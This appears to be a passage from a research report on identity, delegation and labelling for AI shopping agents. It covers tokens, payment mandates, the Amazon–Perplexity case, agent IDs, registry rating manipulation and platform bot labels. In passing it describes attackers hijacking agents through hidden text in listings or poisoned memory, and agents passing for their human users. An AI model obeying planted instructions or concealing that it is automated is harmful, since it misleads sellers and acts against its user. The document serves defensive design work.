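South finds that existing standards work well when one organisation controls the login, the agent and the tools, such as when a company's assistant reads the company's sales records. The bicycle sale already involves three organisations (Errand Co., the marketplace and Maya's provider), and a sub-agent would add a fourth.

Longer delegation chains need a way to narrow permissions at each step, called scope attenuation. The agent can ask a central server for a weaker token to pass on. This keeps cancellation simple, but every handover has to wait for the server. Alternatively, the agent can add restrictions to its own token without contacting anyone, using the Macaroon or Biscuit format. This makes handover immediate, but the issuer may not know who holds the resulting tokens.

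That makes cancellation the hardest part. If Maya changes her mind on Thursday evening, her provider can cancel the grant to Errand Co.'s agent, but South finds no clear way to make the cancellation reach tokens that agents have already passed down a chain. The OpenID Foundation is working on a system for broadcasting such events between services. Until services adopt it consistently, the paper recommends limiting how many times a credential can be used as well as how long it lasts, because a fast agent can do a lot in an hour. Maya's limit of one purchase means that if her cancellation arrives late, she ends up with at most one unwanted bicycle.

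Human approval is another bottleneck. An agent that manages an advertising budget might turn one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds, and a manager who had to approve each one would soon approve them all without reading them. Granting broad permission in advance avoids these requests but gives the agent more power than most tasks require. South suggests fixed budgets and rules for routine actions, with a prompt only for unusual ones, though someone still has to decide which actions are unusual.

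No widely used protocol handles the problem of an agent shared by people with different permissions. The paper describes a finance chief who connects an agent to a group chat. The agent has her access to salary data and might reveal it to colleagues who aren't allowed to see it.

These methods only help if the agent presents a grant, and an agent that clicks through pages in the user's own browser doesn't have to. A marketplace therefore can't assume that agents will use its interface for delegated purchases, even if the interface is well designed.

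### Payment schemes and marketplace rules

Payment companies can make grants more attractive because they decide who gets paid and who bears the loss when a customer disputes a charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as South described it in October 2025, records permission in two steps. Maya's instruction becomes a signed Intent Mandate for one used bicycle at up to $180. Once the agent has found one, a Cart Mandate records the purchase of listing 4471 for $180. Maya can sign the Cart Mandate herself, or the agent can generate it for her if the purchase exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions.

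If Maya later tells her bank that she never agreed to buy a bicycle, the marketplace can produce both mandates. They are the strongest evidence when she signed both. If the agent generated the second, the mandates show what she asked for and what the agent bought, but she can still argue that the purchase doesn't match her request.

The card networks put more emphasis on registering the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, agents sign their requests much as in Web Bot Auth, and merchants look up the keys of agents that Visa has approved. The signature also indicates whether the agent is there to browse or pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents before they can make payments and gives them tokens that replace the customer's card number. A card network can refuse a $190 charge even if the marketplace has checked nothing. But it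 normally receives only a merchant and an amount, so it would let the agent buy a $180 scooter.

These schemes mostly assume the customer already has an account or a card on file. KYAPay, another protocol that South covers, is for an agent's first visit to a service. It puts verified identity claims and payment details in one signed token, so the agent can register and pay in a single step.

Marketplaces differ on whether to let buying agents in. Etsy began accepting purchases made inside ChatGPT in September 2025. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has prohibited "buy-for-me agents" and other automated ordering without human review, unless eBay permits it. Amazon tries to keep outside shopping agents off its store, and its case against Perplexity has become the main legal test of whether it can.

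### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents on its store about a year before the dispute became public. Perplexity agreed but later resumed. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter at the end of October 2025 and sued in November.

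Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet assistant shopped without identifying itself. The company argues that anyone buying for a customer should do so openly and accept a store's refusal, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Perplexity answers that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On that view, if Maya may shop at Amazon, her agent may too, and it no more needs to identify itself than her browser does.

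Both companies also have commercial reasons for their positions. A store can turn away only the agents it recognises, so Comet would be easy to block if it identified itself. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent that goes straight to the product may bypass the ads.

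The court case was about whose permission counts, the user's or the platform's. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. An earlier ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported its case. In that ruling, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users gave that company their logins, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop while the case continues, though she found it a close question, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The order never took effect because stays suspended it during the appeal,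 as Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, reports.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depends on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that its user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It therefore no longer mattered whether Amazon had authorised Perplexity to access them.

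McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges limited their ruling to "access" under the hacking laws and to the facts before them. They did not decide that agents may shop unannounced, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. A footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users. If the shopper is the one accessing the site, a store might pursue the shopper. A ruling in favour of an agent's operator could therefore increase Maya's own legal risk.

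The ruling also would not clearly protect Errand Co., whose agent runs on the company's own servers and contacts the marketplace directly, or Meta's Muse, which launched in September 2026 and runs in Meta's cloud.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. That could matter a great deal, because much of the ruling rests on what those servers do. The complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, so Amazon's terms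 of service are now central to the case.

The evening before, Amazon had started to block Muse. Amazon said Meta never announced that Muse would use the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Constantin reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the service. Meta appears to have begun signing some of Muse's requests about three weeks later.

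Signing its requests may not get Muse back onto Amazon. Google and OpenAI already sign requests from some of their agents, and TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block both companies' agents too. An operator that expects a refusal either way has little reason to identify its agent, which will probably stay on the site longer if it passes for its user. Operators will identify their agents honestly to the bicycle marketplace only if it offers something in return. For example, it could let any agent with a valid grant make offers, and require a human to confirm each purchase made by an automated account without a valid grant.

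## Choosing what an agent ID contains, who issues it and who can revoke it

Errand Co. might run 50,000 shopping agents at once, and the marketplace can't tell them apart by a signature made with the company's key. If each agent has its own ID, the marketplace can distinguish them, but it then has to decide what the ID should contain, whom to trust for each part of it, and who can revoke it.

### An ID for each running agent

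*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving IDs to instances of AI systems, not only to models or companies. An instance is roughly a single chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. The agent haggling over Maya's bicycle and the agent looking for a sofa for her neighbour are separate instances, even if Errand Co. runs both on the same model.

Instances of one model can behave very differently, because their users give them different instructions and an attacker may hijack one of them. If an attacker uses hidden text in a listing to take over Maya's agent, a complaint against the model or Errand Co. would also count against the neighbour's agent, which has done nothing wrong.

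The identifier could look like `errand-shopper-3:8f21c7`, where the part before the colon names the system and the part after it names the instance. The rest of the ID consists of attributes, which are facts it contains or links to. Chan and colleagues suggest that operators start with a system card (a document describing the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They would include the user's identity only in high-stakes settings.

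Software is easy to copy and change, so the proposal includes rules for when an agent counts as new:

| Event | Effect on the ID |
|---|---|
| A user reopens a saved session. | The instance keeps its ID, because its earlier instructions and incidents still matter. |
| A user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both. | Each branch gets its own ID, with a link to the original. |
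| Several instances combine into one. | The combination gets a new ID, which can link to those of its parts. |
| Someone retrains or replaces the model. | The half of the identifier that names the system changes. |

Links between IDs help when an agent delegates work. Suppose a fraudster's agent creates sub-agents at several operators and has each one call a different victim. If the phone company records their IDs, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace IP addresses instead, so IDs would mainly save time in this case. They would help more with a malfunctioning agent that disrupts many websites. Each site can block the agent separately, but if all the sites see the same ID, the operator can tell that their complaints concern the same agent.

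Errand Co. can tie an ID to the agent that sends it by including the ID in the signed part of each request. The marketplace still relies on the company to keep track of which ID belongs to which agent, because Errand Co. signs for all its agents and could attach the wrong ID to any of them. Chan and colleagues leave open how a relying party should decide whether to trust whoever wrote an ID.

### Who would ask for IDs, and where they fall short

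Operators have little reason to offer IDs unless someone asks for them. Chan and colleagues expect demand from governments that investigate fraud, services that want to limit abuse, and businesses that prefer agents they can check. A government could require banks to ask for an agent's ID before it makes a large transfer. A service could limit how many requests agents without an ID can make. Chan and colleagues focus on agents that make large payments or contact people, and they advise services to keep admitting agents without IDs.

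In a simple implementation, Errand Co.'s software creates the agent's ID when Maya opens a session, shows it to her in the app and attaches it to every request the agent sends to other services. The marketplace should then let the seller see the ID, perhaps behind an icon, because the agent's actions affect her.

The scheme relies on operators, so it doesn't cover people who run agents on their own computers. Chan and colleagues suggest that these people would need something like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that automated certificates for websites. Even with an operator, a user can leave an agent's history behind by pasting the old conversation into a new session, or lend an agent with a clean ID to someone else. The information linked to an ID may also be out of date. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. A forged ID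 could also lead investigators to accuse an innocent user, so an ID should not be their only evidence.

An instance also seems too small a unit for punishing bad behaviour. If the marketplace blocks an agent for insulting a seller, the customer can open a new session and get a new ID within seconds. The marketplace therefore also needs a stable identifier for the customer, which need not reveal the customer's name. The proposal's basic definition of an instance also doesn't account for memory. If an assistant remembers earlier sessions, text that hijacked it on Monday can still influence it on Tuesday, under a new ID with no recorded incidents.

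Standards don't yet support all this. In their April 2026 survey, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and rated only one, WIMSE/SPIFFE, ready for production. It identifies running software but doesn't cover what the software may do. The survey also describes five gaps. Nobody can yet verify that an agent still pursues its principal's purpose, trace permission reliably through several agents, or prove that only one running copy uses an ID. The fourth gap is that companies oversee their agents poorly. In an industry survey, they reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents but on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. The fifth is that nobody has measured what it would cost to verify every interaction.

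Cloning is the most serious of these gaps for IDs assigned to individual instances. An operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent under one ID, for example to cast hundreds of votes in a reputation system. Secure hardware can tie a credential to one protected environment, which makes copying harder, but the operator can replicate that environment on other machines.

### Seven possible issuers

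The table compares seven issuers by what they can know of the five claims in the bicycle sale: kind, operator, principal, authority and standing.

| Issuer | What it can know | What it gains by being lax or strict | Who bears the loss when it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Kind, in part: it can tell that its model wrote a text if it runs the model itself. It may know the operator as a customer. | Lax: more customers. Strict: fewer scandals involving its model. | Mostly the people the agent deals with |
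| Operator (Errand Co.) | Kind and operator. It knows the principal and authority as its customer stated them, and standing from its own logs. | Lax: more users and a cleaner record. Strict: continued access to marketplaces. | The seller and Maya first, then Errand Co. if marketplaces block it |
| Platform (the marketplace) | Standing on its own site, the operator if they have a contract, and authority if it checks grants. It can only guess at kind. | Lax: more sales and fees. Strict: loyal sellers, and a pretext for excluding rivals' agents. | Buyers and sellers, unless it refunds them |
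| Domain or certificate authority | Operator, in part: who controls a domain and sometimes the company's legal name | Lax: more certificates at lower cost. Strict: browsers keep accepting them. | Anyone who relied on the certificate, and the authority if browsers drop it |
| Industry registry | Operator, if it checks documents, and standing, if members share complaints | Lax: more membership fees. Strict: a better reputation, and less competition for existing members. | Relying parties, and honest members who share the registry's name |
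| Public blockchain registry | Which key controls an entry and when that changed. For all five claims it has only what people enter. | Lax: fast growth. Strict: less spam, but it is no longer open to all. | Whoever trusted the entry, often with nobody to sue |
| Government | The legal identity of operators and principals, and standing where it has investigated | Lax: lower costs. Strict: easier investigations and more power to monitor people. | The public, which may struggle to get compensation |

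Errand Co. knows more about its agents than any other issuer here, but it also has the strongest reason to describe them too favorably. Certificate authorities have a similar conflict of interest, since many of them sell certificates. Browsers counter it by no longer accepting authorities they catch issuing false certificates, so carelessness can destroy an authority's business. TRUSTe, which was lax in certifying websites' privacy practices, faced no similar check.

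A marketplace can publish a list of the agent ID issuers it accepts, as browsers do for certificates. It can also require each issuer to compensate sellers when a false credential causes a loss, perhaps up to the price of the item. Whether anyone can set such rules depends on how the setting is governed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace can set rules about issuers for everyone who trades there, but nobody can do so for email as a whole.

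Governments can confirm who a person or company is, but their existing schemes don't identify individual agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that the EU designed its digital identity wallet for citizens and that China's filing system registers public AI services. The marketplace couldn't tell from an official entry for Errand Co.'s service which of the company's agents made an offer.

### Keeping the claims separate

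Since different issuers know different things, an ID works best as a short list of claims that names a source for each. The ID of the agent that offers $180 might read:

```
identifier:  errand-shopper-3:8f21c7
claim                                   source
kind:        AI agent                   Errand Co.
operator:    agents.errandco.example    certificate authority
principal:   customer 5d0e              id.example
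authority:   grant 8812                 Maya
standing:    40 purchases, 0 disputes   market.example
version:     3.2                        Errand Co.
```

If the marketplace distrusts one source, it can ignore that source's line and keep the rest. "Customer 5d0e" is a pseudonym for Maya, and the authority line points to her delegation token.

Errand Co. needs a fuller record for its own use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an agent's owner, permitted tools, memory and data sources, its right to create sub-agents, and when a person must approve its actions. The marketplace doesn't need most of this information, and an attacker would find it useful.

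AGNTCY, a project that builds shared infrastructure for AI agents, also separates an agent's identifier from claims about it. Each agent has one lasting ID and any number of "Agent Badges", which are credentials for software to check, not symbols for people. A badge ties the ID to its issuer and to a description of one version of the agent, so each new version gets a new badge. If version 2.08 has a security flaw and 2.1 fixes it, a company can tell from the badge whether it needs to upgrade.

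AGNTCY has no central authority that assigns IDs. Its badges are meant to prevent one company from passing off an agent as another company's, but they don't show that the issuer is honest or competent. In the project's tutorial, a developer registers as an issuer under the name "My Organization" with an account at the login provider Okta, and a free trial account is enough. A marketplace that accepted every valid badge would therefore learn little, and it would still need its own list of trusted issuers.

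### Can one score stand for several claims?

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, lets anyone register an agent and rate other people's. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains between late January and 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. An entry in the registry is therefore poor evidence that a working agent exists.

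The ratings are worse. Reviewers can enter almost any number, and under the same tag, "review", some used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. More than 700 entries on Base record revenue in dollars. The registry's own summary is a plain average, so a single entry can move it to any value. For an agent with *n* ratings that average *m*, the entry needed to reach a target *t* is:

entry = (n + 1) × t − n × m

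Suppose Errand Co.'s agent has 40 ratings with an average of 98. A rival could lower that average to 50 by submitting a single rating of −1,870 (41 × 50 − 40 × 98). Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of submitting a rating at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new wallet. The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers on the three blockchains as coordinated, based on shared sources of funding. Shared funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since unrelated people can get their first money from the same source. However, at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a task, so honest reviewers would be hard to identify anyway. The paper recommends fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a cap on each reviewer's influence and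 proof that the reviewer dealt with the agent.

These repairs would make ratings more reliable, but it still wouldn't make sense to combine different claims into one score. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a risk score for agents in the same registry. Testing companies examine up to five things: the agent's token contract, image, blockchain code, web address and wallet. Each test gives a risk from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the average. Four scores of 0 and one of 100 average to 20, which the standard labels "Low Risk", even if the 100 means that the wallet belongs to a known thief.

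The score averages only the tests that apply. If the thief's agent had only a web address and a wallet, it would score 50, or "Elevated". The thief could lower the score to 20 by adding a harmless image, token contract and piece of code, which would change nothing that matters to a buyer. The buyer can't look up the reason for the score, because only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results. None of the five tests covers the principal or the agent's authority.

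A more elaborate formula has the same problem. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, combines nine factors into a score from 0 to 1. Successful signature checks count for 25%, availability for 15% and feedback from people for 2%. An agent with the worst possible feedback and full marks on everything else would score 0.98, which puts it in the top tier and makes it eligible for financial operations. The tier boundaries are also easy to get wrong. The draft's own example labels a score of 0.82 "standard", but its table puts scores above 0.8 in the next tier up.

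Cronian and Johnson chose a single number because it makes agents easy to compare. A score can compare agents on one claim and one kind of task, such as the share of used-goods purchases that an agent completed without a dispute. It can't represent several claims, because a good result on one hides a failure on another. It also can't represent authority, because an offer is either authorised or not. If Maya's limit is $180, an offer of $190 is unauthorised. The marketplace should check signatures and grants first and reject any agent that fails. It can then use a score for standing to decide how many offers the remaining agents may make.

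### Stolen keys and the time it takes to revoke them

If a thief copies an agent's credential and the credential ends only when it expires, the damage is at most the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. If the agent sends 20 messages a minute, for example, the thief can send up to 20 messages for each minute the credential lasts. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) states this as a general rule and compares these credentials with ones that end after a set number of uses.

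| When the stolen credential ends | Most messages the thief can send |
|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| After 24 hours | 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 |
| After 7 days | 20 × 10,080 = 201,600 |
| After 50 uses | 50 |

The example credential in Fane's draft lasts 24 hours. The draft also keeps an old key valid for seven days by default after an agent replaces it. This grace period lets operators change keys without interruption, but it gives a thief another week to use a stolen key if the operator treats the theft as a routine replacement. After a theft, Errand Co. should suspend the agent, cancel the old key without a grace period and only then reactivate the agent.

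Short lifetimes have drawbacks. With five-minute credentials, each agent needs 288 renewals a day, so Errand Co.'s 50,000 agents would need 14.4 million. If the issuer's server fails, all of them stop within five minutes. Short lifetimes also don't stop someone who has stolen the renewal key from fetching new credentials until the theft is noticed, so operators should store that key separately from the agent.

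Limiting the number of times a credential can be used caps the unauthorised operations a thief can perform with it, however fast the thief's agent works. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent performing 100 operations per time step made 6,000 unauthorised ones with a credential that lasted 60 steps, but only 50 with one limited to 50 uses. The limit applies to each credential, so a thief with ten could perform 500 operations. If several websites accept the same credential, someone also has to keep a shared count of its uses.

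The marketplace can also check with the issuer that a credential is still valid each time an agent presents it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes an alternative called an accumulator, a short published value that represents all valid credentials. Each credential carries a proof that it belongs to the set, and the proof fails after the issuer removes the credential. For the bicycle sale, a five-minute credential with a limit on messages would be enough for haggling, and the marketplace could reserve the slower check with the issuer for payment.

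Each issuer should be able to cancel its own claims. Maya can withdraw her permission, Errand Co. can declare that it no longer runs an agent, and the marketplace can correct the record of 40 clean purchases. The marketplace can also suspend any agent on its own site while it investigates, without waiting for the others. Because rivals might report an agent falsely, a suspension should be reversible, and Fane's draft requires a log of who ordered it and why. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes registered, active, suspended and retired agents, and calls for keeping the records of retired ones. If Errand Co. could delete an agent's history along with its ID, evidence needed to settle disputes would be lost.

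### Sold, altered and abandoned identities

An ID can stay valid while the facts behind it change. In the ERC-8004 registry, each identity is a token that its owner can sell. The registry clears the agent's payment address when the token is transferred, but the ratings are tied to the token's number and pass to the buyer, so a scammer could buy a good reputation.

Banning transfers would also stop legitimate ones. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. A better rule would be to display the date of the last transfer and count an agent's standing only from then. This would catch only sales made through the registry, because privately handing over a password or key leaves no trace there.

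The agent can change too. Errand Co. might get version 3.2 certified and then switch to a cheaper model or tell the agent to bargain more aggressively. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts a hash of the model and its software version into the ID, so that changing either one invalidates the ID. But an operator that rents its model from a developer may be unable to compute the hash, and the marketplace can't easily check it. The hash also doesn't cover the agent's memory, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

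*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists changes to the model or prompt, poisoned memory and unusual activity among the reasons to revoke. Applied strictly, this would require a new certificate even after fixing a typo in the prompt. Errand Co. and its certifier could instead agree that a new model, new tools or a new bargaining policy requires another check, while the company only logs smaller edits. Fane's draft adds monitoring for "drift", such as an agent using abilities it never registered. That can reveal changes the operator didn't report, but only after the agent has acted.

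Operators can also abandon an identity with a bad record and register a new one. Low limits for newcomers make this less attractive, but only if the marketplace applies them to each operator rather than each agent. If every new agent may make ten offers an hour, a swindler with 100 new IDs can make 1,000, whereas he can make only ten if all his agents share one limit. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks of agents that extend trust to one another, so that creating more identities in one part of the network doesn't increase the trust honest agents extend to that part.

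The burden also falls on honest newcomers. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict credential rules favour organisations with the staff to manage credentials, whether or not they are more trustworthy, and that those shut out may move to unmonitored channels. A refundable deposit would give a small operator another way to earn higher limits, and would give the marketplace money to compensate sellers if the operator disappears.

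### IDs as a way to track people

The main objection to agent IDs is that they make agents and their users easier to trace. If Maya's assistant shows the same ID everywhere, websites can link her bicycle search to her medicine purchases and job applications. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookie tracking. They add that advertisers and political groups might try to influence particular agents, and that governments could force operators to reveal who uses the agents.

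An ID can also help attackers. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that attackers could use leaked activity logs to learn which agents are worth attacking and which websites those agents visit. The attackers could then plant malicious instructions on those sites. The same paper warns that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing.

One reply is to give Maya's agent a different identifier at each marketplace, as South and colleagues suggest for users. Her provider would keep a record linking the identifiers in case of legal action. But websites could then no longer recognise an abusive agent from its behaviour elsewhere, which is one of the main reasons for having IDs. They would have to send complaints to the operator or the provider and rely on it to work out which ones concern the same agent.

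Another reply is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Maya's agent could prove that it acts for a real customer without giving her name. Otsuka and colleagues object that the pattern of checks remains visible, including when each took place and who asked for it. They say privacy requires that nobody can connect these events, while investigations depend on connecting them, and they found no framework that achieves both.

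If a marketplace asks the provider before every offer whether Maya's grant has been revoked, the provider can track her agent from site to site. If the provider instead publishes one list covering thousands of grants, the marketplace can download the whole list and look hers up privately, but it may miss a revocation made since the last download.

Requiring agent IDs in fewer places would avoid much of the risk. The marketplace doesn't need an ID from an agent that only reads listings. When the agent makes an offer, a pseudonym that works only on that site is enough for the marketplace to limit or block the customer behind the agent. Errand Co. can keep the record linking the pseudonym to Maya's name and delete it after the dispute period ends.

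## Labelling automated accounts on social and messaging platforms

The bicycle seller never sees Errand Co.'s signature or Maya's grant, so the marketplace has to show the seller a label if it wants her to know that an agent is making the offer. Social networks and messaging services have labelled automated accounts for years, mostly simple programs that post weather reports or moderate discussions. Nearly all of these labels indicate that software runs the account, which is the claim of kind. Some also name an operator, but readers rarely learn whom the software acts for or what it is allowed to do.

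### Who puts the label on

On X and Mastodon, operators declare that an account is automated by changing a setting. This requires almost nothing of the platform and could cover any agent, including one that works through a web browser. Accounts go unlabelled when their operators don't know about the setting or want their agents to pass for people.

Telegram, Discord and Slack themselves label anything that uses their bot interface, the channel they provide for programs (often called an API), so operators can't forget or refuse to apply the label. However, an agent that logs in with a person's password and clicks through the ordinary app gets no label, because it doesn't use the bot interface. The label also doesn't distinguish an AI that haggles from a script that posts football scores, since both use the same interface.

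A platform can also look for signs of automation, such as posts at perfectly regular intervals, and label the accounts it detects. Only this method can identify accounts whose operators hide the automation. However, it works best on clumsy programs and tends to miss agents that imitate a person's pace and habits. It also wrongly flags some people, such as those who paste the same answer into many discussions.

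### Reddit's [App] label

Reddit combines all three methods. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), bots built on Reddit's own Developer Platform get the label "Developer Platform App". Other automated accounts get the label "App", either because their developers registered them or because Reddit identified them.

Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* applies to everyone who develops or uses an app, a category that includes bots and AI agents. Developers must register their apps, create a developer profile and leave Reddit's labels in place. An app also needs a user's explicit consent before communicating with them privately, so Errand Co.'s agent couldn't send an unsolicited private message to someone who had posted a bicycle for sale.

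Before 31 March 2026, Reddit labelled the content that apps posted. Since then, according to Help Net Security, the label has appeared on the account's profile instead, where it is easier to miss because people reading a discussion have to open the profile to see it. But Foundation's marketing newsletter *Reddit Just Declared War on Bots* describes a tag on posts as well, and Social Media Today reports that the label is in the username. Foundation also shows the profile of one bot, u/TextDetectorBot, where the badge opens a note reading "This account is automated". The note doesn't name an operator, though a separate pinned post on the profile gives a contact for technical problems.

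Reddit's [App] label is for bots that follow its rules. Steve Huffman, the company's chief executive, wrote that when you see the label, you will "know you're interacting with a machine, not a person". Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, many of them for spam or malicious automation, and doesn't label them first, so a fraudulent account is unlikely to carry the label.

Foundation told companies to register their Reddit bots before a June deadline, but in the announcement quoted by Help Net Security, Reddit tied the end of June only to a "porting bounty", a reward for moving an app to the Developer Platform. Reddit starts closing its public API to unregistered apps on 12 January 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, points out that Reddit's wording also covers apps that haven't "responded to our outreach", which leaves developers who are still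 negotiating unsure where they stand. Reddit stopped taking new access requests on 31 October 2026, and in March 2027 it will close the public API to everyone else except partners with written agreements.

After that, most permitted bots will run on the Developer Platform, which labels them automatically, whether or not their developers declare them. This should increase the share of bots that are labelled among those whose developers follow the rules. Developers who lose access may give up, or they may have their bots operate a browser while logged in as a person, in which case the bots can only be found through detection.

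In September 2026, Reddit stopped recommending posts from accounts that it had asked to register their automation or pass a human check and that had done neither. For some removed posts, it also began telling visitors that the post came from an automated account that broke its spam rules. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, adds that these explanations cover only a limited set of "high-confidence" cases at first. This limit protects people from false accusations, but it also leaves many suspected bots without any visible mark.

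### X's "Automated" label and its rules for bots

An operator labels a bot on X by opening the bot account's settings, choosing "Automation" and linking the account that manages it. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the label appears under the name and handle on the bot's profile and shows who manages the bot. It "may also appear" on posts. The label is more useful than Reddit's because it identifies both the kind of account and its operator, although the link leads only to another X account, whose owner may use a pseudonym.

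X's pages differ on what an operator must do. Its developer guidelines list three duties: switch on the label, name the operator in the bot's profile text, and link an account that a human manages. X's *Developer Policy* requires only that a bot account make clear what it is and who is responsible for it, and suggests a line in the profile as a good way to do this. The page about the label still describes invitations to a test group. An operator would be wise to meet all three duties.

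X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, don't mention the label at all. They govern what a bot may do:

- An AI bot that replies to posts needs X's written approval in advance.
- A bot may reply only to people who have asked for or clearly invited contact, and only once per interaction.
- It may send direct messages on the same condition. X's example of an invitation is a person who messages the bot first.
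- It may not like posts.
- It may not work by scripting the website. X may permanently suspend accounts that do.

These rules discourage labelling. If Errand Co. labels its agent and follows them, the agent probably can't open a conversation with a seller, whereas an unlabelled agent that passes for Maya can. The ban on scripting also excludes some agents even if they are labelled. X defines automated accounts as ones that act through its API, so an agent that clicks through the site in Maya's browser can't comply by declaring itself.

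Twitter, as X was then called, at first rewarded operators for labelling their bots. Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it* reported that labelled bots would be exempt from the company's audits. This encourages honest developers to label their bots, but it also encourages spammers to do so, because their bots would then get less scrutiny. A safer reward would do no harm if spammers received it too, such as a clear way to appeal against a suspension.

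### Bot marks on messaging services and Wikipedia

Developers create Telegram bots through an account called BotFather. These bots have "bot" under their names, and their usernames normally end in "bot" too. Discord and Slack put a small "APP" tag beside the name on each message, so a reader doesn't need to open a profile. Slack also lets a member authorise an app to post under the member's name. Discord forbids developers to automate ordinary user accounts, but accounts automated despite the ban get no tag.

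WhatsApp labels business accounts but not bots. A shopkeeper who types every reply and a company that uses an AI agent to answer customers can both have a business account, so the label doesn't help customers tell whether a person or an AI agent is replying.

Mastodon is a network of independently run servers. When an owner marks an account as automated, the server changes the account's type in its data from "Person" to "Service". Other servers receive that data and can show the label to their own users, which makes this one of the few labels that can carry over from one service to another.

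Wikipedia's English edition has the strictest requirements for bot operators. Before a bot starts editing, its operator normally has to describe the task to a group of volunteers and run a trial under their supervision. An approved bot gets a flag that puts a small "b" beside its edits in the list of recent changes, and its user page has to identify the operator. The flag also hides the bot's edits from that list by default, so editors can concentrate on changes made by people. This reduces scrutiny of the bot, as Twitter's exemption does, but on Wikipedia someone has already examined the bot.

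| Platform | Who assigns the label | Does it name an operator? | Does it follow a quoted or forwarded message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit, after registration or detection | No | No, if it appears only on the profile |
| X | The operator | Yes, by linking the managing account | Not reliably |
| Telegram | Telegram, for every bot account | No | A forward names the bot, unless the forwarder hides the sender |
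| Discord | Discord, for every app | No | No, a forward leaves out the author |
| Slack | Slack, for messages posted as an app | It names the app, not its developer | A shared copy links to the labelled original |
| WhatsApp | No bot label, only a business mark | It names the business | No, a forward leaves out the sender |
| Mastodon | The account's owner | Only if the owner adds it to the profile | A boost (repost) names the account, but the label is on the profile |
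| Wikipedia | Volunteers, after a review | Yes, on the bot's user page | Copied text has no mark, but the page history names the bot |

The last column matters because people often see a message somewhere other than where the agent posted it. If the seller forwards the $180 offer to her husband on WhatsApp, he sees the text and the word "Forwarded", but no sign that an agent wrote it. A platform can keep the label on copies made inside its own app by storing it in the message's data and copying it along with the text, but it can't do this for screenshots.

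### When people and agents share an account

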